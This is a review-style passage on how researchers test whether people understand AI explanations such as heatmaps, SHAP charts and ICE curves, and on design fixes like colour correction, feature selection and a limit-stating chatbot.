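Researchers test whether people understood an explanation in five main ways. They ask people to rate how important each feature was to the model, answer factual questions about the explanation, predict the model's outputs (forward simulation), state the model's rule, or say how well they think they understood. The results can disagree. In the experiment with shifted heatmaps, nearly half of the people who predicted the model's outputs well did not state its rule. This makes more sense if understanding consists of several abilities that people can have separately.

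### Which ability, and understanding of what

Speith and colleagues describe understanding as a set of abilities, which they group into six clusters. Baer and colleagues adopt this account. The table applies the clusters to the earlier example of a lender whose score peaks at five credit accounts. The applicant has seven accounts and sees that they contributed −2.

| Ability | What the applicant can do |
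|---|---|
| Recognizing | Say what the −2 refers to |
| Assessing | Notice if a score is unreasonable |
| Predicting | Estimate the score of someone with four accounts |
| Intervening | Work out that closing an account would help |
| Explaining | Describe how the score rises up to five accounts and then falls |
| Designing | Specify a scoring rule that meets the lender's requirements |

This account requires researchers to name the ability they care about. An applicant who wants a better score needs to be able to intervene, while an auditor may only need to assess. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves, adopts the same account and counts people as understanding something if they have at least one of the abilities. This standard is easy to meet, since an applicant who knows only what the −2 refers to would meet it. The paper also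 distinguishes understanding how information is presented from understanding its content.

A test score can also reflect different kinds of knowledge. According to Baer and colleagues, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) distinguish people's mental models of the domain, the AI system and the explanation in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. For example, someone might correctly predict that a lender's model will reject an applicant who has missed payments. They may know how lending works, how this model works, or that red bars mark features that lower the score. A researcher can't tell which from the correct prediction alone.

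The next table compares the five instruments. Its stages are the steps a reader takes with a heatmap: seeing the display, judging importance, drawing conclusions about the model and predicting its outputs.

| Instrument | What a good result shows | What else could produce it | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of perceived importance | Ratings follow the scores shown | Matching colours to numbers without thinking about the model | Judging importance |
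| Factual questions | The person knows what follows from the explanation and what doesn't | Guessing, knowledge of the subject, a habit of answering "cannot tell" | Drawing conclusions |
| Forward simulation | The person can anticipate the model | Knowing the correct answer, naming the most common output | Predicting |
| Stating the rule | The person can put the model's behaviour into words | A vague phrase that the researchers accept | Drawing conclusions |
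| Self-reported understanding | The person feels that they understand | A clear display, general confidence, an accurate model | None directly |

### Ratings of importance and ratings of quality

Importance ratings have the advantage that researchers can check them against the known scores. But people can do this task by matching colours to a scale, without understanding what the scores mean. They could do it perfectly even with the random scores that Schuff and colleagues used. Ratings can therefore reveal a misreading, but accurate ratings don't show that the person could draw any correct conclusion from the heatmap.

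Other researchers ask people how good an explanation is, which is a different question from whether they understood it. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, had 200 crowdworkers rate heatmaps of cat and dog photographs from 1 to 10. They then measured how closely each heatmap matched two reference maps, which they call ground truth. One was the outline of the animal. The other combined the areas that ten people had marked as most relevant, so a face could count for more than a flank.

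The ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with the match to the outline and 0.43 with the match to the combined map, so even the match to the combined map accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings (0.43²). Nobody rated any heatmap below 3, although some scored under 0.3 out of 1 against both reference maps. People lowered their ratings more when a heatmap missed part of the animal than when it marked the background, and the blocky style of LIME maps also affected their ratings.

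Mohseni and colleagues treat these patterns as biases, but a classifier can rely on the background, so someone who doesn't lower a heatmap's rating for highlighting it may be reasonable. Both reference maps show where people think the evidence is, and the researchers say they did not intend to measure faithfulness to the model. The ratings and the reference maps both measure plausibility rather than understanding.

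### Scoring factual questions

Factual questions test whether people know what follows from an explanation. Suppose a researcher writes ten statements about the applicant's −2 for people to mark "true," "false" or "cannot tell." Four follow from the explanation or contradict it, such as "The number of accounts lowered the score compared with the average." The other six go beyond it, such as "One more account would raise the score," so the right answer is "cannot tell."

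| Reader | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cannot tell" | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 60% |
| Reads the explanation perfectly but never answers "cannot tell" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 40% |
| Reads it perfectly and notices two of its limits | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 60% |

Someone who ignores the explanation and calls every question unanswerable can beat someone who reads it all correctly but tries to answer every question, and can tie with someone who also notices some of its limits. With six answerable questions and four unanswerable ones, the first reader would score 40% and the second 60%, and reversing the mix would reverse the scores. The total therefore depends partly on the mix of questions the researcher chose. Using five of each doesn't help much, because both readers would then score 50%.

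Real tests can have a similar mix. In the interviews about Alex's credit score, 7 of the 12 combinations of question and explanation had no answer, so a person who always said "there is no answer" would have been right 58% of the time.

Researchers should report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately. It also helps to report how often people answer "cannot tell" to answerable questions. Suppose two people each answer "cannot tell" to five of six unanswerable questions. If one also gives that answer to one of four answerable questions and the other gives it to three, the first can mostly tell the two kinds apart, while the second is mainly cautious.

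In an online trial with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues measured separately how well people understood the information in an explanation and how well they recognized unsupported inferences. They point out that evaluations of conversational explanation systems have mostly tested whether people understand the AI model, which doesn't show whether they understood the explanation.

A test this short gives little information about any one person and is better suited to comparing groups. Someone who guesses "true" or "false" at random on every question has a 31% chance of getting at least three of the four answerable questions right.

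### Predicting the model and stating its rule

Baer and colleagues argue that forward simulation is a minimal requirement. If an explanation doesn't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to use, it is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice. Outside such a setting, though, people can predict well for other reasons.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard a prediction score can be to interpret. In its experiment, 183 people saw photographs of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would decide that fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right about 75% of the meals, and the screen also showed the true fat percentage. Participants predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly, which is well above the 50% expected from guessing but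 below the roughly 75% they would have scored by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right.

When the AI's explanation was wrong, however, the participants still predicted about 40% of its decisions. Someone who always gave the correct answer would presumably have got nearly all of these wrong, so the participants weren't simply doing that. But 40% is also worse than guessing. Researchers should compare prediction scores with those of people who saw no explanation and with those of simple strategies, such as always naming the correct answer or the model's most common output.

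People are less likely to get a model's rule right by luck when they describe it in their own words than when they choose from a list. But the result depends on how well they express themselves and on who marks the answers. In the study by Baer and colleagues, two coders agreed on 86.5% of the 200 descriptions before they discussed the rest. Someone who saw a shifted heatmap could also describe the highlighted part of the curve accurately and still be marked wrong, because the model had used a different part. Marking each description twice, once against the explanation and once against the model, would help separate understanding the explanation from understanding the model.

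Baer and colleagues suggest using interviews or asking people to think aloud to find out what participants had learned if they predicted well but named the wrong rule. Thinking aloud may itself change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to talk through their decisions about the meals, 8 preferred the explanation that most people had preferred in the prediction task, whereas most people who made the same decisions silently had preferred the other one. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations, though with only 11 people this is tentative. The order of the tests could also matter because, as Mohseni and colleagues note, participants can't unlearn an evaluation. Someone who has just answered six questions about what an explanation leaves out will probably read the next one more carefully, so it seems best to test prediction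 first or to use separate groups.

### Satisfaction scales

Researchers often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to measure how well people feel they have understood. It is a questionnaire of seven statements that people agree or disagree with. According to Baer and colleagues, nobody has properly checked that the scale measures what researchers take it to measure. Baer and colleagues used five of the statements and analysed each one separately.

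Averaged across the four groups, the five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with one another but of at most 0.24 with prediction accuracy. Correlations this high among the ratings imply a Cronbach's alpha (the usual measure of a questionnaire's internal consistency) above 0.9, which researchers normally consider excellent. The ratings evidently measure something consistently, perhaps a general impression of the explanation, but it has little to do with whether people can predict the AI.

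People can also feel that they understand an AI's recommendation without seeing any explanation. In a second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." The average rating was 3.67 out of 5 among those who saw only the AI's recommendations and 3.84 among those who also saw explanations. A researcher who tested only the second group might have credited the explanations with a feeling that people mostly had without them.

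Explanations may even make mistakes look better. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that people who saw similar examples as explanations for a classifier's answers judged its mistakes to be more correct. People also trusted the classifier less, and found it less reasonable, once its error rate exceeded about 4%. Their ratings of a system therefore depend on its accuracy as well as on its explanations.

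### How many people a test needs

Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people in each of their four groups. They assumed that accuracy would be spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.95. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12, here 0.60/√12 ≈ 0.173. The standard error of a group's average is 0.173/√50 ≈ 0.024, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 0.05, either side of that average.

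But their main question was whether groups differed, and the uncertainty in both averages affects a difference:

standard error of a difference = √(0.173²/50 + 0.173²/50) ≈ 0.035

Comparing two averages instead of estimating one widens the interval from about 0.05 to about 0.07 either side, even if accuracy varies only as much as assumed. Accuracy actually varied more, with standard deviations of 0.237 for fully correct heatmaps and 0.179 for those with 85% overlap. With 51 people in each group, the standard error of the difference was 0.042, which widened the interval to about 0.08 either side. The estimated difference was 0.066, so the result was inconclusive.

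A longer test would have reduced the variation only slightly, because most of it came from real differences between people. If each person's answers are independent, chance on the 20 test predictions accounts for only about 15% of the variance in the group with fully correct heatmaps. So even an endless test would have lowered that group's standard deviation only from 0.237 to about 0.22.

If the true difference is 0.066, the researchers would have needed about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it with their one-sided test. The large study of photographs by Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group, and studies of that size will often miss differences that matter.

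### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, and only 128 (0.7% of the total) had tested an explanation on people.

The true share is probably much higher. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so a paper that described its experiment only as a "user study" would not count. The abstracts of Baer and colleagues and of Buçinca and colleagues wouldn't match either, although both papers report experiments with people. Suh and colleagues respond to doubts about their search by arguing that even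 a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. That review covers a more select group of papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but by either figure only a minority of papers tested their explanations with people.

Many existing tests would reveal little about comprehension. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations amounted to asking people whether they thought something was explainable, or whether the new method was more explainable than an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

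### Language models as participants

Testing people takes time and money, so some researchers, including Mayne and colleagues, use language models as readers instead. But the earlier comparisons with people suggest that a language model is a better substitute for a careful reader than for a typical one.

Language models are useful for rejecting explanations. If a capable model can't predict anything from an explanation in words, the explanation probably doesn't contain much that people could use. But people may still fail to make correct predictions from an explanation that works for a model.

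Using language models to test heatmaps is harder to justify. A model given a list of words and scores doesn't receive the coloured boxes, so it can't make the mistakes that people make because of a word's length or the colour of the word next to it. A model that reads an image of the heatmap might make mistakes, but we have no particular reason to expect the same ones people make.

Sample sizes also become misleading. A researcher can run one language model 200 times and get a very narrow confidence interval, but the interval describes how much that model's answers vary, not how much people's would. The runs might all succeed or all fail, even on a task that only some people can do.

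Researchers who want to use a language model to simulate participants could first test both the model and people on some of the explanations. The model's accuracy would need to match people's on average and also be higher or lower on the same explanations, since a study that compares explanations depends on those differences.

### Whether decisions matter more

One might object that none of this matters if people make good decisions. Buçinca and colleagues argue that prediction tasks make people pay attention to explanations they might ignore when making a decision. To test this, they had 102 other people judge the fat content of the same meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations, explained for half of the meals with photographs of similar meals and for the other half with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized.

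| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Making decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Making decisions: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction scores did not favor either kind of explanation, but the photographs helped people reject bad recommendations. Even so, people who made decisions trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

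This is good evidence against choosing an explanation by how much people trust it. It is weaker evidence against prediction tasks, because it covers only one pair of explanations and a task in which the true answer was on the screen. The two kinds of explanation also did not differ significantly in overall decision accuracy.

If an explanation is meant to improve decisions, researchers should measure those decisions. But decisions can improve without understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, so users could learn when to reject its answers without understanding how it produced them. And some readers have no separate decision for researchers to measure. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses gender, for example, needs a correct conclusion about the model.

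Comprehension tests can also help explain why decisions went wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists too demanding and followed the AI to avoid the effort. In one example, the AI had mistaken beets for bacon. Asking people which ingredients the AI had recognized would show whether those who accepted a bad recommendation had skipped the list or had read it and missed the mistake.

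## What narrows the gap: display, stated limits and dialogue

The right fix depends on where readers go wrong. Different colours might help someone who overestimates the importance of long words, but they won't help an applicant who reads every colour correctly and then takes a negative contribution as advice.

### Correcting the colours

Schuff and colleagues tried to cancel the distortions in advance. Their software lightens words that people tend to overrate and darkens words they tend to underrate. It calculates the size of each adjustment with the statistical model from the main English study, which predicts how important each word will seem on the latent scale.

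The software makes two predictions for each word. One, p, is for the word as it appears in its sentence. The other, p_ref, is for the neutral reference word with the same score. Their difference is the predicted bias:

b = p − p_ref

Each prediction is an average over all 7,500 combinations of the study's 50 participants and 150 sentences, so no single person's rating habits determine the colours.

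Suppose that a score adds 8 times its value to the impression, and that one word's length adds 0.4 relative to the reference word. If the word's score is 0.50, p is 4.4 and p_ref is 4.0, so the bias is +0.4. Showing the word in the colour for 0.45 would remove the bias, because 8 × 0.45 + 0.4 = 4.0.

With a whole sentence the calculation is harder, because a word's rank among its neighbours also affects the ratings, and changing one colour can change the rank of every other word. The software therefore works in small steps:

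1. It starts by giving every word the colour for its original score.
2. It takes one word and calculates b, using the current colour for p and the original score for p_ref.
3. If b is positive, it makes the word slightly paler. If b is negative, it makes the word slightly darker. The colour always stays between white and full red.
4. It does the same for the remaining words, then starts again with smaller steps.

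In round k of n, the step size is α(1 − (k − 1)/n)², where α is the size of the first step. With 100 rounds, the step shrinks to a quarter of its original size by round 51 and to almost nothing by the last.

In one example, the review "many thanks 2scompany ...", the model predicts that readers will overrate "thanks" and underrate the other parts, especially the dots. After 100 rounds, "thanks" is paler, everything else is darker, and nearly all of the predicted bias is gone. In other examples, the procedure removes 76% to 100% of it. These percentages come from the same model used to choose the colours, so they don't show whether real readers would be less biased.

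Schuff and colleagues checked this with the new participants in their integrated gradients study, who rated plain heatmaps, corrected heatmaps and bar charts. Ratings of the corrected heatmaps did not drift significantly over the session, but neither did ratings of the plain ones, so there may have been little drift to remove.

Word length still affected how readers rated the corrected heatmaps. The effect had a different shape from before, but the researchers judged it equally distorting. One possible reason is that the correction subtracts the length effect found in the first group of readers, so if the second group responds to length somewhat differently, the difference remains. Most of the other distortions also remained.

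The correction also raised the ratings overall, by 1.11 units on the latent scale, or about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. The rise was concentrated among the paler words, so the correction made unimportant words look more like moderately important ones. A uniform rise would have done little harm, since people could still have compared words with one another.

### Whether corrected colours misreport the scores

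In a corrected heatmap, two words with the same score can have different colours, so a reader who matches a colour to a printed scale will get the wrong number.

A colour correction designed for the average reader will mislead some others, because nearly every participant in the main study had their own rating habits. In the earlier example, someone who isn't influenced by word length would see 0.45 where the score is 0.50. If all readers made the same error, it would seem reasonable to call the corrected display honest, since colour is only a means of conveying a score and readers would get the right impression. Schuff and colleagues suggest estimating each person's habits as they use the system, particularly to deal with beliefs about which words ought to matter.

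Correcting for readers' beliefs is harder to defend than correcting for word length. A reader who gives a red full stop a low rating may have good reason to doubt that the model relies on full stops. Making the full stop darker to compensate would push that reader to accept the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. The statistical model can't separate such doubts from misperceptions, and the procedure corrects for both.

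Correcting colours for the order in which reviews appear in a session makes records harder to compare. The same review with the same scores might appear in two different sets of colours, and an auditor comparing saved images could wrongly conclude that the model had changed. Printing the exact scores beside the corrected colours could avoid some of these problems, but readers would then have two signals that disagree.

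### Bars and colour maps

Bars avoid these compromises because their heights can match the scores exactly. Schuff and colleagues also gave every word a bar of the same width, which removed the effect of word length.

People still judged words relative to the rest of the sentence when shown bars, although the researchers had also expected each bar's visible minimum and maximum to prevent this. This suggests that the lack of a fixed scale wasn't the only reason people compared words. Perhaps they took "important" to mean "important compared with the other words". Bars lowered the ratings by about 0.4 points overall, but scores and ratings were otherwise related in much the same way as with the plain heatmap. Bars are probably the better choice when accuracy matters, although users of the medical documents mentioned earlier found them less useful than other kinds of highlighting.

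For photographs, designers can also change the colour map, the rule that turns scores into colours. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three colour maps as part of their work on CUE, a model of how people understand explanations. CUE divides understanding into perceiving the display, comprehending its content and interpreting what it means for the AI. If a colour map makes a heatmap easier to perceive, it should also help people comprehend and interpret it.

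The 455 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each saw 16 photographs with heatmaps and judged whether the AI had classified each photograph correctly. The heatmaps used one of three colour maps: a strong blue-white-red map, a softer version called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which its designers intended for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the colour maps and averaged 51.4%, about the same as guessing.

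The task was probably too hard to reveal any difference. Random guessing on 16 photographs would have given scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and the actual figure was 10. People also seem to have judged the AI correct almost as often when it was wrong (67%) as when it was right (70%), yet they reported an average confidence of 73%.

Labarta and colleagues found clearer differences in how participants experienced the task. The 78 who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were less confident than the others and found the task harder. The table shows the size of these differences, where 0 means no difference and 1 would mean that everyone without an impairment gave a more favourable rating than everyone with one.

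| Colour map | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The researchers' conclusion that Cividis widened the gaps it should have narrowed may go too far, because they did not test whether the gaps were larger for Cividis than for blue-white-red. The p-values they report for Cividis and Coolwarm would also fit groups about a quarter of the stated size, and with groups that small, the differences between Cividis and blue-white-red could be chance. It is safer to conclude that a palette designed for accessibility did not visibly help the people it was meant for, which is still a reason to test such palettes on them.

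### Scoring phrases instead of words

Changing the colours cannot fix a score assigned to the wrong unit. In the "not good" review, the Shapley value of +0.05 for "good" hides two large effects. If the software treats "not good" as one feature, the phrase gets a score of 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, which is the whole change in the output. "Good" then has no score of its own, so a reader can no longer conclude that the model barely uses the word.

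The second review model, in which each word has a fixed effect, would give the phrase the same −0.40. Grouping therefore removes a misleading number but doesn't show how the two words interact.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups themselves. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs, then select pieces of text to separate or combine. The software removes groups in different combinations, asks a language model for ten answers to each altered text, and approximates Shapley values from how often the answer changes.

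In their example, a language model advises against a restaurant for a customer who won't eat raw meat, because the restaurant serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences pointed to the two that contained these facts. The user then split them into phrases such as "signature and only dish" to see whether the model had used the decisive details. The phrases scored high, which the user took as confirmation that the model had reasoned correctly.

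People who choose their own groups can keep regrouping until the scores match what they expect. CafGa tries to guard against this with deletion and insertion tests, in which phrases scored 0.96 and sentences 0.77. But part of that improvement may come from the smaller groups, since deleting a phrase can change the answer while removing far fewer words than deleting a sentence. Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge some circularity, because both the explanation and the test work by removing text.

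Ten people made explanations with CafGa. Four machine-learning experts then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods and chose the most helpful of the three. They preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time on average. This is well above the 33% expected by chance, but it comes from only four people and about 40 choices. It also measures preference, and people naturally divide a text in ways that other people find sensible, so the result may reflect plausibility more than understanding.

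Grouping words into phrases might worsen the distortion caused by length. Phrases vary in length more than single words do, and CafGa shows its scores as a heatmap, so a long phrase gets a large block of colour. If readers respond to the coloured area, as they seem to with single words, they may overrate long phrases. Showing the scores as bars would avoid this.

### Choosing features that people understand

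Tabular data has a similar problem with units. An explanation that cites "Gtp" (a liver enzyme) means little to someone who has never heard of it, however clear the chart is.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*) dealt with this before training the model. They asked people to rate their understanding of each feature in two datasets, one about customers who leave a telephone company and one about medical signs of smoking. For each dataset, they took the eight or nine most informative features, kept the five that people understood best, and trained a model on those. A comparison model used the five most informative features, regardless of how well people understood them. In the medical data, selecting for understanding replaced Gtp and serum creatinine with age and weight.

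The two kinds of model, each limited to five features, were about equally accurate, so choosing familiar features made little difference. In the medical data, for example, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers) was 75.5% and 75.4%. But a model with all the medical features reached about 83% in a preliminary test, which suggests that the five-feature limit lowered accuracy considerably.

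Participants read explanations of both kinds of model, written as sentences. When 59 people rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50, those using familiar features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, but neither difference was significant. When another 60 people saw two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better, they preferred the one with familiar features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and 71.6% for the medical data.

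These results are compatible, since a direct comparison can reveal a small difference that separate ratings miss. But Rossberg and colleagues did not test what participants understood, and they recommend doing so in future work. Familiar features could help or hurt on such a test. A reader who knows what weight is can notice if a model uses it in an absurd way. But the same reader has more beliefs about weight than about serum creatinine, and so has more to draw on when guessing what the explanation leaves out.

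Unlike the other repairs, this method changes the model, so it can't help someone who has to understand a model already in use.

### A chatbot that checks the question

Even with better colours and features, readers can still draw conclusions outside an explanation's scope. In the interviews about Alex's credit score, showing people the right chart often wasn't enough to correct them. Xuan and colleagues therefore redesigned their chatbot to explain why people couldn't answer the question from the first chart, and called the result Explanation Navigator.

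They drew on research into refutation texts, which correct a false belief by naming it, explaining why it is false and giving the right answer. Readers revise their beliefs more reliably after such a text than after one that gives only the right answer.

Suppose that the applicant with seven credit accounts sees the contribution of −2 and asks, "Should I open another account?" The system responds in four steps:

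1. It works out what the applicant wants to know, here how the score would change if the number of accounts changed.
2. It checks whether the current explanation can answer this, using a file that the researchers wrote. For each type of explanation, the file describes its purpose, how software generates it and which conclusions it doesn't support.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system explains why. The contribution compares the applicant's current details with those of an average applicant, so it doesn't show what a change would do.
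4. It shows an explanation that can answer the question, here an ICE curve, and explains why this one is suitable.

The original chart stays on the screen so the applicant can compare it with the new one. A language model (GPT-5.1) interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary software calculates the charts, so the language model can't invent the numbers. The system mentions only the limit that matters for the question, because a full list would leave readers to work out which limits were relevant.

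The language model still makes mistakes. It chose the right tool for 83 of the 100 user questions that Xuan and colleagues checked.

### The trial with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. About half saw SHAP contributions (feature importance) and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group also used a version of the chatbot that stated the limits but stopped after the third step. A third group used the full system.

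Everyone first studied two sample applicants. Then, without the chatbot, they answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the other six the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Explanation and questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation shown |
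|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Feature importance, all ten | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| ICE curves, answerable | about 76 | about 72 | about 89 |
| ICE curves, unanswerable | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| ICE curves, all ten | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |

The totals for feature importance don't quite match their parts. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the first group's total should be 0.4 × 67.6 + 0.6 × 28.7 ≈ 44.3%, and the third group's should be 71.6%. The improvement is about 27 points either way. The paper gives no percentages for the answerable questions about ICE curves, so the values in that row are calculated from the other two rows.

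Stating the limits helped people recognize unanswerable questions, and showing a second explanation helped considerably more. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people learn what each chart is for by contrasting the two. People can more easily remember that a curve doesn't rank features after seeing a chart that does.

### Caution, practice and time

For feature importance, people's accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 12 points with both versions of the chatbot, so they had learned something about the chart. If several minutes of hearing about its limits had only taught them to answer "cannot tell", they would have given that answer to these questions too, and their accuracy would have fallen.

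The results for ICE curves are less clear. If the calculated values are right, people who heard only about the limits did slightly worse on answerable questions than people who had no chatbot, as we would expect if hearing about the limits made them more cautious in general. However, the paper reports no significant difference between the two chatbot groups on these questions, even though the gap between them would be 17 points and the smaller gap of 13 points between the full system and no chatbot was significant. One of the published figures may therefore be wrong. Reporting how often each group answered "cannot tell" to answerable questions would help to show whether people became more cautious in general.

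The chatbot groups also had more practice. They spent an average of about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. Before using the chatbot, they read that their goal was to find out what they could and could not learn from the explanation. The instructions suggested questions to ask, some of which closely resembled those on the test. For example, one suggested question was whether improving an applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score, and on the test, participants had to say what would happen to the score if a given feature changed.

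The six unanswerable questions were of three kinds, each asked about two applicants, so someone who remembered one more limit of the chart could gain 33 percentage points. The full system beat the explanation alone by 37 points for feature importance and 44 for ICE curves. That is a real improvement, but it may amount to remembering one or two facts about one type of chart for a few minutes. The researchers did not test people again later or on another subject.

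The comparison between the two chatbot groups is the strongest part of the trial. Extra time and practice can't easily explain why the full system did better than the limits alone, because both groups read the same instructions, asked a similar number of questions (12.1 and 11.4), and their time with the chatbot differed by only about a minute.

The trial can't show whether stating the limits of the first explanation is necessary, because no group used a chatbot that showed the second explanation without stating them. Xuan and colleagues left out such a group because that kind of chatbot had failed to correct people in the interviews. But those interviews involved nine people and used a different test, and a fourth group would have provided much better evidence.

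Even with the full system, participants gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Real users may not seek as much help as the participants, who had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant and on average asked only one or two more than the required ten in total. The system can correct a misreading only when a question reveals it, and someone who is sure that a negative contribution means "increase this" has no reason to ask.

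Designers who go by ratings of the explanation could also remove the part that helped. People who heard about the limits of the feature-importance chart gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail than people who had no chatbot did. They were right, because the chart leaves out things they might want to know. The second explanation brought this rating back up, so it may be easier to persuade designers to state limits if they can also offer a way round them.

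### Captions

A fixed caption takes less work to build than a chatbot and reaches readers who don't ask questions. The trial offers some evidence on the simplest kind of caption, because the group without a chatbot also read a note on what their chart showed. The note for feature importance said that the chart showed how each factor had contributed to the applicant's current score. This is accurate, but people with only the note recognized just 28.7% of the unanswerable questions, so describing what a chart shows evidently does little to convey its limits.

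A caption could instead name the most likely misreading. For the applicant with seven accounts, it might read: "This compares you with an average applicant. It does not show whether you should open or close an account. The curve below shows that." This caption has the main parts of a refutation text and takes a few seconds to read. The closest equivalent in the trial was the chatbot that stated only the limits, but it was answering people's own questions, which may have made its replies easier to remember. A caption's writer also has to anticipate the misreading, and the interviews found different misreadings for each type of chart.

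Captions can also introduce errors. Rossberg and colleagues generated their sentences from a template that reports whether each number is above or below average and whether the feature supported the prediction. If the lender used such a template, the applicant with four accounts would read that having fewer accounts than average had raised the score. Every part of this is true, since the average is five and the contribution is +1. But the applicant could easily conclude that fewer accounts are better and close one, which would lower the score by 3 points. The chart alone shows only that the number of accounts helped. Adding "fewer than average" suggests that a lower number is better, which the Shapley value does not show.
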